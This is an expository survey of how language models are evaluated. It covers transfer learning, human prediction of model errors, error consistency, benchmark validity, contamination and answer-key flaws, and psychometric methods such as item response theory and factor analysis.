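A model trained only on artificial data offers a clearer test, because its developers know that the training contained nothing from the tested domain. In *Learning to Learn a Language*, Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich (2026) trained a model with about 300 million weights on 150 billion bytes of computer-generated sequences. Each sequence came from a new random generator made up of 8 to 32 variables that influenced one another by randomly chosen rules. Eight of the variables determined the next byte. Some variables changed only every few steps, which created long-range dependencies like those in real text.

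The researchers then fixed the weights, gave the model Wikipedia text in six languages, and measured its predictions in bits per byte. A model that assigns equal probability to all 256 possible bytes scores 8, and one that always assigns the correct byte a probability of 1/2 scores 1. After a million bytes of context, about 200,000 English words, the model scored between 0.9 and 2.4, depending on the language.

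The model's weights no longer changed, so it learned about each language in context. A general method for finding patterns had transferred from its training on artificial sequences. But ordinary compression programs also start without knowledge of a language and improve as they read, so a falling number of bits alone doesn't show that the training was useful. Comparing the model with such programs on other data gives better evidence. On source code, the model needed 1.54 bits per byte, while the best of three compressors needed 1.82. On DNA, the model's advantage was only 0.05 bits.

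Natural language influenced the design, because the researchers chose the generator's settings by how well the training transferred to natural language. The model also predicts Wikipedia less well than modern language models do, and predicting bytes accurately doesn't show that it can answer questions about a text. The study did not measure how much training on the artificial sequences reduces the number of real examples a model needs, which would require further training on real text, with and without the artificial sequences beforehand.

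### Why transfer in commercial models is hard to measure

Suppose a company releases a model that is better than its predecessor at both mathematics and contract law. The mathematics training may have improved its legal reasoning, or the company may have added legal material to the training data. Outsiders usually can't tell which, because they don't know what the training data contained. Hu and colleagues initially compared 18 open models whose developers had disclosed their data for reinforcement learning. Mixed data and different training methods still made the effects hard to separate, so the team trained its own models on single domains.

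Outsiders also lack a control, which would be a version of the commercial model with the same training except for the mathematics. Companies rarely release one. The previous model is a poor substitute because its size, pretraining data and fine-tuning may all differ. For the same reason, outsiders can't tell from a commercial model's scores alone whether each new skill needs its own expert data.

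The result also depends on where the experimenter draws the boundary between tasks. In Li and colleagues' study, the ratio of 0.28 from puzzles to mathematics is based on an average of three tests. The ratio is 0.72 on MATH500 alone and 0.19 on CountDown, a game of reaching a target number by arithmetic. Puzzle training would therefore seem to provide most of the benefit of mathematics training if MATH500 were the only test of mathematics, but little of it if CountDown were.

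Researchers can run controlled experiments on open models, but the results may not apply to commercial ones. In Li and colleagues' study, two of the six effects changed direction between two versions of the same 7-billion-weight model, and those versions are far more similar to each other than either is to a commercial model.

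## Whether models fail where people expect them to

Most users look at some of a model's answers and guess how it will do on other questions, rather than studying transfer between tasks. This usually works with people. A teacher who sees a pupil multiply 47 by 38 correctly can assume that the pupil can also add the two numbers. A model is predictable in this sense if people who have seen some of its answers can tell which other questions it will get right. These predictions come from observers, unlike the model's own stated confidence.

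According to *Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2024), people making such guesses assume that the chance of success rises with the test-taker's ability and falls with the item's difficulty, and that the same items are difficult for everyone. Under these assumptions, a mistake on an easy item is especially strong evidence of low ability. Suppose strong pupils solve 99% of easy items and 70% of hard ones, while weak pupils solve 80% and 20%. A weak pupil is 20 times as likely as a strong one to fail an easy item, but only 2.7 times as likely to fail a hard one. This reasoning breaks down if the items that are easy for people are not the ones that are easy for the model. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) warns that researchers make this error too, because human-like answers lead them to expect human-like generalisation.

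### The human generalisation function

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, measured the "human generalisation function", which gives a person's belief that a model will answer question x correctly once the person has seen its answer to another question, x′.

Participants in an online survey first estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly. They then saw a model's answer to a different question and could revise their estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks in the benchmarks MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard. Most random pairs of questions left estimates unchanged because few people saw a connection between the two questions, such as one about a television comedy and one about arithmetic. The team therefore ran the survey in stages. After each stage, it trained BERT, a small language model from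 2018, to predict which pairs would change people's estimates, and then used more pairs of that kind. The survey produced 18,972 examples. The team reserved 492 of them for testing and showed each of these to at least eight people.

People's inferences were fairly predictable. BERT distinguished pairs that changed beliefs from pairs that didn't with a discrimination of 0.81 (chance is 0.5), while a baseline that used only whether the first answer was correct reached 0.60. Wrong answers also tended to change beliefs more often than correct ones.

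Vafa and colleagues then compared these beliefs with the actual answers of eight models on 500 random pairs of questions. They did not survey people about each pair, but used BERT to estimate what people would believe. Let y be 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if not, and let b be the estimated belief that it will. The score is

average of [y·b + α(1 − y)(1 − b)] / average of [y + α(1 − y)].

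The weight α sets how much wrong answers matter. It corresponds to a person who uses the model only when they are at least α/(1 + α) sure it will answer correctly, so α = 1 means a threshold of 50% and α = 99 means a threshold of 99%.

| Model | 50% threshold | 90% threshold | 99% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (7B) | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.392 |
| Llama-2 (70B) | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.381 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.379 |

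GPT-4 had the best score of the eight models at the 50% threshold and the worst at 99%. Vafa and colleagues conclude that when mistakes are costly, more capable models can do worse on the questions people choose to give them. They illustrate this with two imaginary models that both do arithmetic perfectly. One can do nothing else, and its user gives it only arithmetic. The other can also do multivariable calculus, but not the simpler single-variable kind. Its user reasonably assumes it can do both, asks it single-variable questions too, and so gets more wrong answers than the first user, despite having the more capable model.

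This can happen, but the measurements are weak evidence that it did. The gap between GPT-4 and Alpaca at the 99% threshold is only 0.013, and the table gives no margins of error. When α is large, the score is almost exactly people's average doubt, 1 − b, about the questions the model got wrong. People would have been about 62% confident in GPT-4 on the questions it failed, and about 61% confident in Alpaca on its failures. The number of questions each model failed hardly affects the score. If Alpaca failed 60 questions in 100 and GPT-4 failed 30, people who relied on each model in proportion to their confidence would accept about 36 wrong answers from Alpaca and 19 from GPT-4. The results therefore show that people were no better at anticipating GPT-4's failures than Alpaca's, but they don't show that people would have accepted more wrong answers from GPT-4.

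In a smaller experiment by the same team, which used 585 pairs of questions in chemistry and logic, participants predicted other people's answers better than those of language models. The more confident they were about a person, the more often they were right, but this relationship was less clear for models. Only 15 people supplied the human answers. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) found the same advantage when participants predicted choices instead of correct answers. One reason may be that people expect an AI system's abilities to be correlated. According to *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), they continue to expect this after seeing evidence against it.

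### Difficulty concordance

Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues studied three families of language models in *Larger and More Instructable Language Models Become Less Reliable* (*Nature*, 2024). They examined difficulty concordance, the extent to which a model's errors fall on items people find hard; avoidance, where a model declines to answer; and prompt stability, whether different phrasings of a question lead to the same result.

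Zhou and colleagues found that the models made some errors even on easy items, so there was no level of difficulty below which nobody had to check their answers, as there would be with perfect concordance. Andreas Kaltenbrunner, a data scientist who commented on the study for Science Media Centre Spain, highlighted another finding, that the larger and more extensively trained models tended to give plausible wrong answers where they might have declined to answer.

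When a model declines fewer questions, its answers can become less trustworthy even as its accuracy rises. Suppose an older model answers 50 of 100 questions correctly, gets 10 wrong and declines 40, while its successor answers all 100 and gets 75 right. Accuracy rises from 50% to 75%, but the share of given answers that are correct falls from 83% to 75%.

The models in both studies are now old, but Zhou and colleagues later collected dozens of examples of the same problems in newer models such as o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Because these examples were hand-picked, they show that such errors still occurred, but not how often. Later research has measured concordance more systematically, usually as a correlation between how difficult each item is for people and for models. A value of 0 means that human difficulty does not predict the model's errors, and 1 means that it predicts them perfectly.

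Results vary widely on whether models struggle with the same problems as people. Dreyfuss and Raux tested ChatGPT 3.5 on 414 school mathematics problems. It solved 82% of them, compared with 67% for the average person, and its errors were unrelated to how hard people found the problems. *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) used the *New York Times* word puzzle Spelling Bee, with data from 10,000 solvers per puzzle. Correlations between human and model difficulty ranged from 0.28 for one of Alibaba's Qwen models to 0.42 for Claude Haiku, with GPT-5-mini at 0.41.

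LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, compared people with two reasoning models on 400 puzzles from ARC-AGI-1. In each puzzle, the solver works out a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. Qwen3.5-27B solved 81% of the puzzles and GPT-OSS-120B solved 72% at its highest reasoning effort, while people solved about 60% at the first attempt. The rank correlations between puzzle difficulty for people and for the models were only 0.30 to 0.34. A correlation of 0.3 accounts for about 9% of the variation in rank, so knowing which puzzles people find hard helps little in predicting where one of these models will fail.

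*Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) found a much closer match, with a correlation of 0.67, on 160 items that ask for the most plausible explanation. People scored 48.7% on items that at least three quarters of the models failed, and 84.6% on items that at least three quarters of the models solved.

Part of the difference comes from averaging. The figure of 0.67 comes from comparing the average of many models with the average of many people, which removes much of the chance variation in individual results. LeGris and colleagues compared people with one model at a time, on ten attempts per puzzle. The lower figures are closer to what a user would experience, because a user also works with one model at a time. The material matters too. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) cites research in which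 models preserved much of the human order of difficulty, though how much varied widely between subjects and tests.

The newer evidence suggests that human difficulty is some guide to where models fail, but it also supports the finding that human difficulty is unreliable for predicting failure on a single item. Because the studies used different items, we can't tell from them whether model errors have tracked human difficulty more closely since 2024.

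Asking a model which questions people find hard is not a good substitute for human data. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) found that GPT-5's estimates correlated at 0.34 with actual human difficulty, compared with 0.44 for the older GPT-4.1. The models' estimates agreed more closely with one another than with the human results.

### Jagged ability profiles

Researchers call a model's abilities "jagged" when it does well on one task and badly on another that looks similar. The term comes from a 2023 field experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, in which AI assistance greatly improved management consultants' work on some realistic tasks and made it worse on others that seemed comparable. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) argues that jaggedness is difficult for users because errors are local (they affect only some of a group of similar prompts) and opaque (users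 can't tell in advance which ones). *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* (2026) says that systematic measurement of jaggedness is still at an early stage.

The spread of a model's scores across domains depends on both how uneven its abilities are and how hard each test is. A model that scores 90% in language and 60% in planning may be worse at planning, or the planning test may be harder. Converting each score into a percentile among human test-takers would make the domains comparable. The spread of those percentiles would still need to be compared with the spread for individual people, whose abilities are also uneven.

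*Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) estimated the abilities of several AI systems on eight dimensions. The systems had broadly similar relative strengths and weaknesses and differed mainly in their overall level. Language, social cognition, and knowledge of facts and meanings were among the strongest abilities. Planning and object permanence (knowing that things still exist when out of sight) were among the weakest. If this pattern holds more widely, experience with one model helps predict another's weaknesses, even if experience with people does not.

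A profile is only useful for prediction if it stays the same when conditions change. *From Checklists to Clusters* (2025) proposes measuring this by testing a model in ten domains, retesting it under altered conditions, such as with delays or without its usual tools, and correlating the two sets of scores. The correlation depends only on the profile's shape, so it is still 1 if every score falls by 20 points. But if a model's abilities are nearly even, with all ten scores between 79% and 81%, random changes of a point or two can make the correlation very low even though the model's performance has hardly changed.

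### Error consistency

Concordance uses average human difficulty. To compare two individual test-takers, researchers use error consistency, which Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, introduced for comparing people with image-recognition networks. It is Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, applied to whether each answer is right or wrong. If two test-takers have accuracies p₁ and p₂, they agree by chance on a share of items equal to

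c(chance) = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂),

and error consistency is the excess over chance, divided by the largest possible excess:

κ = (c(observed) − c(chance)) / (1 − c(chance)).

Two test-takers with 80% accuracy agree by chance on 0.64 + 0.04 = 68% of items. If they actually agree on 74%, κ is 0.06/0.32 ≈ 0.19. On a test of 100 items, each fails 20. They would share about 4 failures by chance, and with κ = 0.19 they share 7. Three extra shared failures are not much evidence that their errors are related, because κ would vary between tests of this length with a standard deviation of about 0.1 even if the errors were independent.

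On images with conflicting shapes and textures, Geirhos and colleagues found that κ averaged 0.33 between pairs of people but only 0.07 between people and ResNet-50, a common image-recognition network. ResNet-50 and a brain-inspired network had a κ of 0.71 with each other. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), which tested how people and vision models group visual elements, found that κ between pairs of people varied widely, from 0.15 to 0.81, with an average of 0.49. A model that has a κ of 0.2 with one person may therefore agree with that person as much as some other people do.

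Two properties of κ complicate its use on language models. First, random variation lowers it. If a model solves every item with probability 0.8, the expected κ between two runs of that model is 0. Second, unequal accuracy limits how high κ can be. If a model scores 95% and a person 75%, they can agree on at most 80% of items, so κ cannot exceed 0.27 even if the person failed every item that the model failed. Models that outperform people will therefore tend to look less human on this measure, whatever their errors are like.

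The third problem is that κ counts two different wrong answers as agreement. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) developed a version for multiple-choice questions that counts agreement only when two models choose the same option, and that also uses the probabilities they assign to each option. They found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reached the same conclusion by measuring how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong.

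The pattern also appears in current models. In *FinGREAT* (2026), a test of classifying financial texts, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each misclassified 35 of 483 passages, and 27 of those passages were the same. If their errors were independent, they would have shared only 2 or 3. These counts imply a κ of about 0.75. Some of the overlap may come from ambiguous passages, which people might misclassify too.

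Comparisons between language models and people have mostly reported correlations instead of κ. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) also measured how closely people's answers correlated with one another, which is the reference such comparisons need. In 15 of its 22 combinations of everyday-reasoning question category and prompt format, the answers of Google's small model gemma-4-12b correlated with those of individual participants as closely as the participants' answers did with one another. On ARC puzzles, by contrast, LeGris and colleagues found that models agreed better with one another (correlations of 0.49 to 0.82) than with people, although three of the four configurations were the same model at different levels of effort.

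### Different errors and inferior ability

Error consistency (κ) stays the same when the two test-takers are exchanged, so a low κ can't show that a model is inferior to a person without equally showing the reverse. A pocket calculator also fails differently from a person, and nobody concludes that it is worse at arithmetic. It never fails to carry a digit, but it may return an error for a number too long for its display, which a patient person could handle on paper.

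Comparing the ability of a model and a person requires measuring their accuracy on a specified family of tasks. ChatGPT 3.5 did worse than people on the mathematics problems that people found easy, but better on the whole set. The better choice therefore depends on whether someone needs only easy problems solved or the whole range. Whether failures on easy problems show a lack of understanding is a separate question, and answering it requires a premise about what understanding involves.

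Two systems that make different errors may still reason in the same way. Geirhos and colleagues treat similar errors as a necessary condition for two systems to use the same strategy, but random mistakes can make their errors less similar even when they share a strategy. LeGris and colleagues took a short program that solves each puzzle and used a language model to search for small changes to it that would reproduce a particular wrong answer. They found such changes for about half of the human and machine errors.

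The reconstructed errors of people and models had much in common. The most frequent error in both was choosing the wrong feature, such as always colouring the rightmost object red when the rule was to colour the least common one. Both also tended to use rules simpler than the correct one. Statistical classifiers could hardly distinguish human errors from those of the two model configurations that were more accurate than people. People and models may therefore make similar kinds of mistakes on different puzzles. But the method is more likely to reproduce errors that resemble the correct rule, and stranger ones may be among the half of errors it could not reproduce.

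### Costs and benefits for users

Unexpected errors are harmful even if they imply nothing about ability, because people assign work according to their expectations. Dreyfuss and Raux tested this with two sets of mathematics problems. People solved 78% of the easy set and 23% of the hard set, while the AI solved 66% of each. With equal numbers of both, giving everything to the AI yields 66% correct answers, giving everything to people yields about 51%, and giving people the easy problems and the AI the hard ones yields 72%.

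Participants assigned 60 problems, one at a time, and learned the result of each before making a final choice. When the AI had a name and was presented as human-like, 34% gave it both sets of problems, compared with 15% when it was presented as a "black box". The share who divided the work correctly was 55% with the human-like AI and 73% with the black box. Each group had fewer than 60 people, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

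Users can also reject a good system because its mistakes look foolish. In a field experiment, Dreyfuss and Raux showed parents real errors by a parenting chatbot that was mostly accurate. These wrong answers were all equally useless, but some were closer to the question. Asked which car seat to buy, for example, a chatbot might explain where to install one or recommend a brand of baby food. After seeing the stranger kind of error, 39% of participants chose a link to the chatbot over one to parenting articles, compared with 49% after the more reasonable kind.

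Checking the answers is a partial remedy. Wout Schellaert, who co-wrote the *Nature* study, argues in AlphaGalileo's *Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable* that user supervision is not the solution, because people rely too much on models and fail to recognise wrong results. A reviewer who solves each item independently avoids this problem, and catches more errors if the reviewer and the model make their errors on different items. If both have 80% accuracy, both are wrong on 4% of items at κ = 0, 7% at κ = 0.19 and 20% at κ = 1.

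A second language model may be a poor reviewer for the same reason. In the *FinGREAT* results, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each made 35 errors, 27 of them on the same passages. Comparing their answers would be certain to expose only the 8 errors that each model made alone. It would expose the shared errors only where the two models gave different wrong answers.

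## What ability a benchmark score measures

People usually want to know whether a model can do mathematics, write software or plan a project, rather than how many questions in a particular benchmark it can answer. Social scientists call such an ability a construct, a quantity that testers cannot observe directly and have to infer from performance. Construct validity is the degree to which a score supports claims about the construct. Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl set out the idea for psychological tests in 1955. Evidence of construct validity is even more important when testing models than when testing people, because a model's success on hard tasks is a less reliable sign than a person's that it can also do easier ones.

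### Four kinds of evidence

| Evidence | What testers check | Example for a mathematics benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Whether the items cover all important parts of the ability | The test includes geometry and large numbers as well as short sums |
| Predictive | Whether the score forecasts later performance | Models with higher scores make fewer mistakes in tax returns |
| Convergent | Whether the score agrees with other tests of the same ability | Models that do well also do well on another mathematics benchmark |
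| Discriminant | Whether the score agrees less with tests of other abilities | The correlation with a history quiz is weaker |

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) gives an example of content that a benchmark leaves out. The mathematics competition AIME does not allow calculators, so its problems use numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic simple. A high AIME score therefore doesn't show that a model can handle large numbers.

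Discriminant evidence is hard to obtain because models that are good at one task tend to be good at most others. If a mathematics test correlates as strongly with a history quiz as with another mathematics test, the scores are not evidence of a separate mathematical ability. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) compared the scores of 4,395 models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard and found an average rank correlation of 0.64 between two tasks. The correlation reached 0.93 for two tasks about looking up attributes in a list, and fell to 0.11 between a task on the plausibility of sports statements and a logic puzzle about liars.

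### A review of 445 benchmarks

Bean and colleagues examined how benchmark makers support their claims. They began with 46,114 articles published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search reduced the set to 2,189, and screening with GPT-4o mini reduced it to 522. Then 29 expert reviewers checked these by hand and kept 445, each of which presented a new or substantially changed benchmark.

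| Practice | Share of the 445 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defined what the benchmark measures | 78.2% |
| Presented evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Compared results with similar benchmarks | 35.2% |
| Compared results with human performance | 32.4% |
| Drew items at random, at least in part | 17.1% |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | under 10% |

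Nearly half of the definitions (47.8%) were contested. For example, "harmlessness" has no agreed meaning. In 12.3% of the benchmarks, all the items came from datasets that were easy to obtain, and in another 27.0% some of them did.

These figures describe what the articles report, which can differ from how valid the benchmarks are. A benchmark can be valid even if its makers never argued that it was, and the 53.4% includes articles whose authors only suggested that their design captured users' intentions better. Reviewers also disagreed fairly often. On 46 articles that two people reviewed, agreement was 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review.

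Bean and colleagues recommend that benchmark makers define the phenomenon they want to measure, measure nothing else, choose representative items, document the weaknesses of any data they reuse, prepare for leaks of the test items, apply statistical tests, analyse the models' errors and justify the benchmark's validity. Measuring nothing else is often the hardest. For example, 21.1% of the benchmarks they reviewed required some answers in a structured format, which can itself be difficult for a model. A tester can measure that difficulty separately, or allow retries when only the format was wrong.

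The review applies this advice to GSM8K, the collection of school word problems. Its makers attribute the problems' difficulty to a combination of reading comprehension and logical reasoning, so the review suggests rating how much of each skill every problem needs. The problems also require arithmetic, but a tester could remove this requirement by accepting an expression such as 12 × 7 + 5 and using a calculator program to evaluate it. Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K generally valid as a measure of performance on school mathematics, but want a clearer argument for any conclusions about logical reasoning drawn from it.

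### Leaked items, flawed answer keys and saturation

Even a well-designed test gives misleading scores if its items have leaked into the training data. Suppose a model could solve 70% of a test unaided but has memorised the answers to a random fifth of the items. It will score 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 76%, and the extra 6 points may exceed the gap between two competing models. Bean and colleagues note that leaks are likely even when developers act in good faith, and that memorising closely related text can be enough to distort a score. They also describe a slower effect, in which developers keep the training techniques that raise the score on a popular benchmark, and those techniques gradually become tailored to it.

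One safeguard is a canary string, a unique sequence of characters that benchmark makers place in their files. Developers can search for the string and remove files containing it from their training data, and a model that can reproduce it was probably trained on those files. Benchmark makers can also keep some items private and compare a model's scores on the private and public items.

Answer keys can also be wrong. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real software problems, with automatic tests that check whether a model's repair works. In February 2026, OpenAI released an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, at least 59.4% of them, or about 82 problems, had tests that reject correct solutions. This percentage doesn't apply to the whole benchmark because the 138 problems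 weren't a random sample, but the 82 problems mean that at least 16.4% of the 500 have flaws. Tests that reject correct repairs are probably rarer among the problems that models usually solve. Tests that accept wrong repairs may be more common there, and an audit of failures would miss them.

If the tests for those 82 problems accepted only one particular solution each, an excellent programmer who had never seen those solutions would score about 84%. A model could score higher by remembering them. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, so a very high score on this benchmark could reflect memory as well as programming ability.

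Errors are also common in benchmarks of research-level mathematics. In June 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI published a corrected version of its benchmark FrontierMath that addressed errors in 42% of all the problems, as described in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. A wrong answer key lowers the score of a model that can solve the problem but does not affect one that cannot, so these errors distort comparisons between the best models most.

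The hardest part of FrontierMath also shows how quickly a test can become saturated, meaning the best models score too close to the maximum for it to distinguish them. When Epoch launched this part in July 2025 with 50 problems, the best score was about 5%. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the 43 problems of the corrected version, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, and Epoch declared it saturated. That result sets a lower limit on the model's mathematical ability but no upper limit.

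### Item response theory

Accuracy gives every item the same weight. Item response theory, a long-established method in educational testing, instead estimates how difficult and how informative each item is. In its two-parameter version, the probability of a correct answer is

P = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the item's difficulty, and a is the item's discrimination, which sets how steeply the chance of success rises with ability. A model whose ability equals an item's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it.

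| Item | Discrimination a | Difficulty b | P if θ = 0 | P if θ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1 | −1 | 73% | 88% |
| Medium | 2 | 0 | 50% | 88% |
| Hard | 1 | 1 | 27% | 50% |

If model X solves the easy and medium items and model Y solves the easy and hard ones, both have an accuracy of 67%. Each model's total is the sum of the a values of the items it solved, and its most likely ability is the θ at which the expected total equals that sum. Y's total is 1 + 1 = 2. At θ = 0 the expected total is 0.73 + 2 × 0.50 + 0.27 = 2, so Y's estimated ability is 0. X's total is 3, which gives an ability of about 0.83.

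X ranks above Y even though Y solved the hardest item. When all models answer the same items, each item's discrimination determines how much it counts, and its difficulty does not affect the ranking. Difficulty matters when models answer different items, because the method uses it to place all the models on one scale.

*Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues, 2025) chooses items separately for each model. An item gives the most information about a model when its difficulty matches the model's ability, so the program re-estimates the ability after each answer and picks the most informative remaining item. The team estimated each item's discrimination (a) and difficulty (b) from the results of 102 models and tested the method on saved versions of six others. To check validity, they used each version's result on one benchmark to predict its rank on another benchmark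 of the same ability. The average error in rank was smaller than with earlier ways of choosing items. The largest improvement was from 20.0 to 10.1 places, and the smallest was from 8.7 to 8.6. The team also found that many items with low discrimination had wrong answer keys, so the method can help to find such errors.

The ability scale has no natural zero or unit, because only the difference θ − b affects the probabilities. Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE*, gave it a unit by comparing the estimated difficulty of METR's tasks with the time people needed for them. Each unit of difficulty corresponded to about 2.26 times as much human time, and this relationship accounted for 81% of the variation in the logarithm of the times.

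The values of a and b depend on which models' results were used to estimate them. Suppose a new training method makes one kind of hard item easy but leaves other equally hard items as they were. The old difficulty values would then overestimate the new models' ability on a test with many items of the first kind. The method also assumes that, for a given ability, success on one item does not help predict success on another. Ten variants of the same word problem would violate this assumption.

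### Factor analysis

Item response theory usually starts from the assumption that a test measures one ability. Factor analysis starts from the correlations between many tests and looks for a smaller number of unobserved quantities, called factors, that could explain them. In matrix form it is

x = Lf + e,

where x contains a model's scores, f its factor values and e the errors specific to each test. L contains the loadings, which set how strongly each test depends on each factor. If two tests have loadings of 0.8 and 0.7 on one factor and depend on no other, their correlation is 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. The analysis works backwards from the observed correlations to the loadings. In the exploratory form, the researcher fixes only the number of factors. In the confirmatory form, the researcher specifies in advance which tests depend on which factor and checks whether the data fit.

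Kearns describes two earlier studies that applied factor analysis to language models. Burnell and colleagues found three factors in the results of 29 models, which they named language modelling, reasoning and comprehension, but the fit was poor. Ilić and Gignac used 591 models and tried to sort benchmark tasks into categories from a theory of human abilities, but could not get an acceptable fit. They did get one from a statistical model with a general factor, which accounted for 65.6% of the variance in scores and which they called "Artificial General Ability".

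A general factor can appear even if no general ability exists. Suppose programming skill and historical knowledge both increase with model size, which accounts for half the variance in each, but are unrelated among models of the same size. Their correlation across models of all sizes is then 0.5. Factor analysis would find a common factor, which would be model size.

The method also assumes that the sample represents a stable population, and Kearns doubts that language models form one. Companies may release only the models that do well in internal tests, and new models quickly change the patterns researchers find in old ones. Human populations change much more slowly, and people have nothing comparable to the number of weights, which a model's designers set.

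#### Allowing for model size

Kearns therefore built a "structured capabilities model" in which a language model's size affects five unobserved capabilities, which in turn affect its scores. It allows for errors specific to each test and uses an S-shaped relationship between capability and score, because scores cannot rise above 100% or stay far below the level of guessing. Kearns fitted it to the scores of the 4,395 language models and compared it with versions that left out size, the S-shape or both.

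Adding size improved the Akaike and Bayesian information criteria (AIC and BIC), which penalise unnecessary parameters, but the version without size did slightly better on measures of absolute fit. Kearns reports that one factor accounted for 72% of the shared variance in an ordinary linear factor model, and interprets that factor as a stand-in for size. In the structured model, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%.

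The dominant factor disappeared mainly because of the shape of the curve, though, rather than because the model allowed for size. The S-shaped version without size gave almost the same split, at 41%, 37% and 14%. The three large factors in the structured model also still correlated with size.

Kearns then tested whether the capabilities help to predict performance on a new task. For each of the 19 tasks, Kearns estimated the capabilities from the other 18. Kearns then used the 80% of models with the lowest scores on the remaining task to estimate how its scores depend on those capabilities, and predicted the scores of the top 20%. The average squared error was 1.16, compared with 1.47 for an existing method that does not allow for test-specific errors and 3.56 for a prediction from size alone. The difference between 1.16 and 1.47 was far from statistically significant (p = 0.637), and about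 70% of it came from a single task. Capabilities estimated from several tests clearly predict performance better than size does, but there is little evidence yet that this way of estimating them is the best.

### Two planning abilities

In *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked whether planning is one ability. They tested 11 open models on the 1,040 items of ACPBench-Hard, which has eight kinds of planning task. They tested most of the models under three conditions: answering directly, reasoning first, and keeping notes in files while searching for a solution.

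The team compared two ways in which several abilities might combine. In a compensatory model, strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another. In a noncompensatory model, a task needs every ability, so the probabilities multiply:

P = σ(θ₁ − b₁) × σ(θ₂ − b₂).

If a model's first ability is 3 units above the difficulty and its second is 1 unit below, P is 0.95 × 0.27 ≈ 0.26. Adding the two differences first would give σ(3 − 1) ≈ 0.88.

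A noncompensatory model with two abilities had the lowest AIC and BIC. Huang and colleagues call the first ability operational reasoning. In a delivery puzzle, it would cover whether a truck can load a parcel now and what the situation will be afterwards. The second, structural enumeration, would cover whether a parcel can ever reach a certain place and what must happen in every successful plan. Operational reasoning improved with the size of the language model and with reasoning before the answer, while structural enumeration barely changed.

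The statistical case for exactly two abilities is weaker than it looks. The compensatory model in the comparison adds all of a model's abilities with equal weight, so it is really a one-ability model with superfluous parameters and could not have fitted much better than the plain one-ability model. The one-ability model is also at a disadvantage because it gives every item the same discrimination. In addition, BIC depends on the sample size n, and the published values imply n = 9, since BIC minus AIC equals the number of parameters times (ln n − 2). The study had more than 10 test takers, and with n = 10 or more, the one-ability model would have had the lower BIC. Predictions of held-out answers do support more than one ability, but four did slightly better than two.

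An experiment gives better evidence for the distinction between structural and operational ability. When Qwen3.5-27B received a verified list of everything reachable in a puzzle, its accuracy on one type of reachability question rose from 56.9% to 70.0%. Its estimated structural ability also rose, while its operational ability did not change measurably. Irrelevant text of similar length had no effect. When the model had to write a program to produce the list itself, accuracy fell to 35.4%, mostly because the program represented the puzzle wrongly. So this model could use such a list much better than it could make one. The results cover only formal planning puzzles and models with at most 27 billion weights, and they may not hold for leading commercial models.

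### Demand scales

Item response theory and factor analysis both estimate a model's ability using results from a population of models. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) avoid this dependence in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* by rating what each item requires before any model attempts it.

They wrote rubrics for 18 dimensions. Eleven are cognitive, such as logical reasoning and modelling other minds, and five cover fields of knowledge. The last two are atypicality (how unlikely the item is to have appeared elsewhere) and volume, which reflects how long the item takes. An item with ten easy sums, all of which must be right, has a high volume but needs no more mathematical skill than a single sum. Each scale runs from 0, for no demand, to 5 and above. In the team's example, predicting where Sally will look for a marble that Anne has moved without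 her knowledge may be level 4 for modelling other minds and level 0 for quantitative reasoning. They use a separate number for how hard it is to guess the answer.

GPT-4o then rated 16,108 items from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks, about 290,000 ratings in all. On a sample, its ratings had an average correlation of 0.86 with the consensus of five people. The ratings for an item form its demand profile, and the profiles of all the items in a benchmark show what it measures. For example, a test based on civil service examinations was presented as a measure of logical reasoning, but it also makes considerable demands on several other abilities. Several tests of reasoning about time had too narrow a range of difficulty to separate weak models from strong ones.

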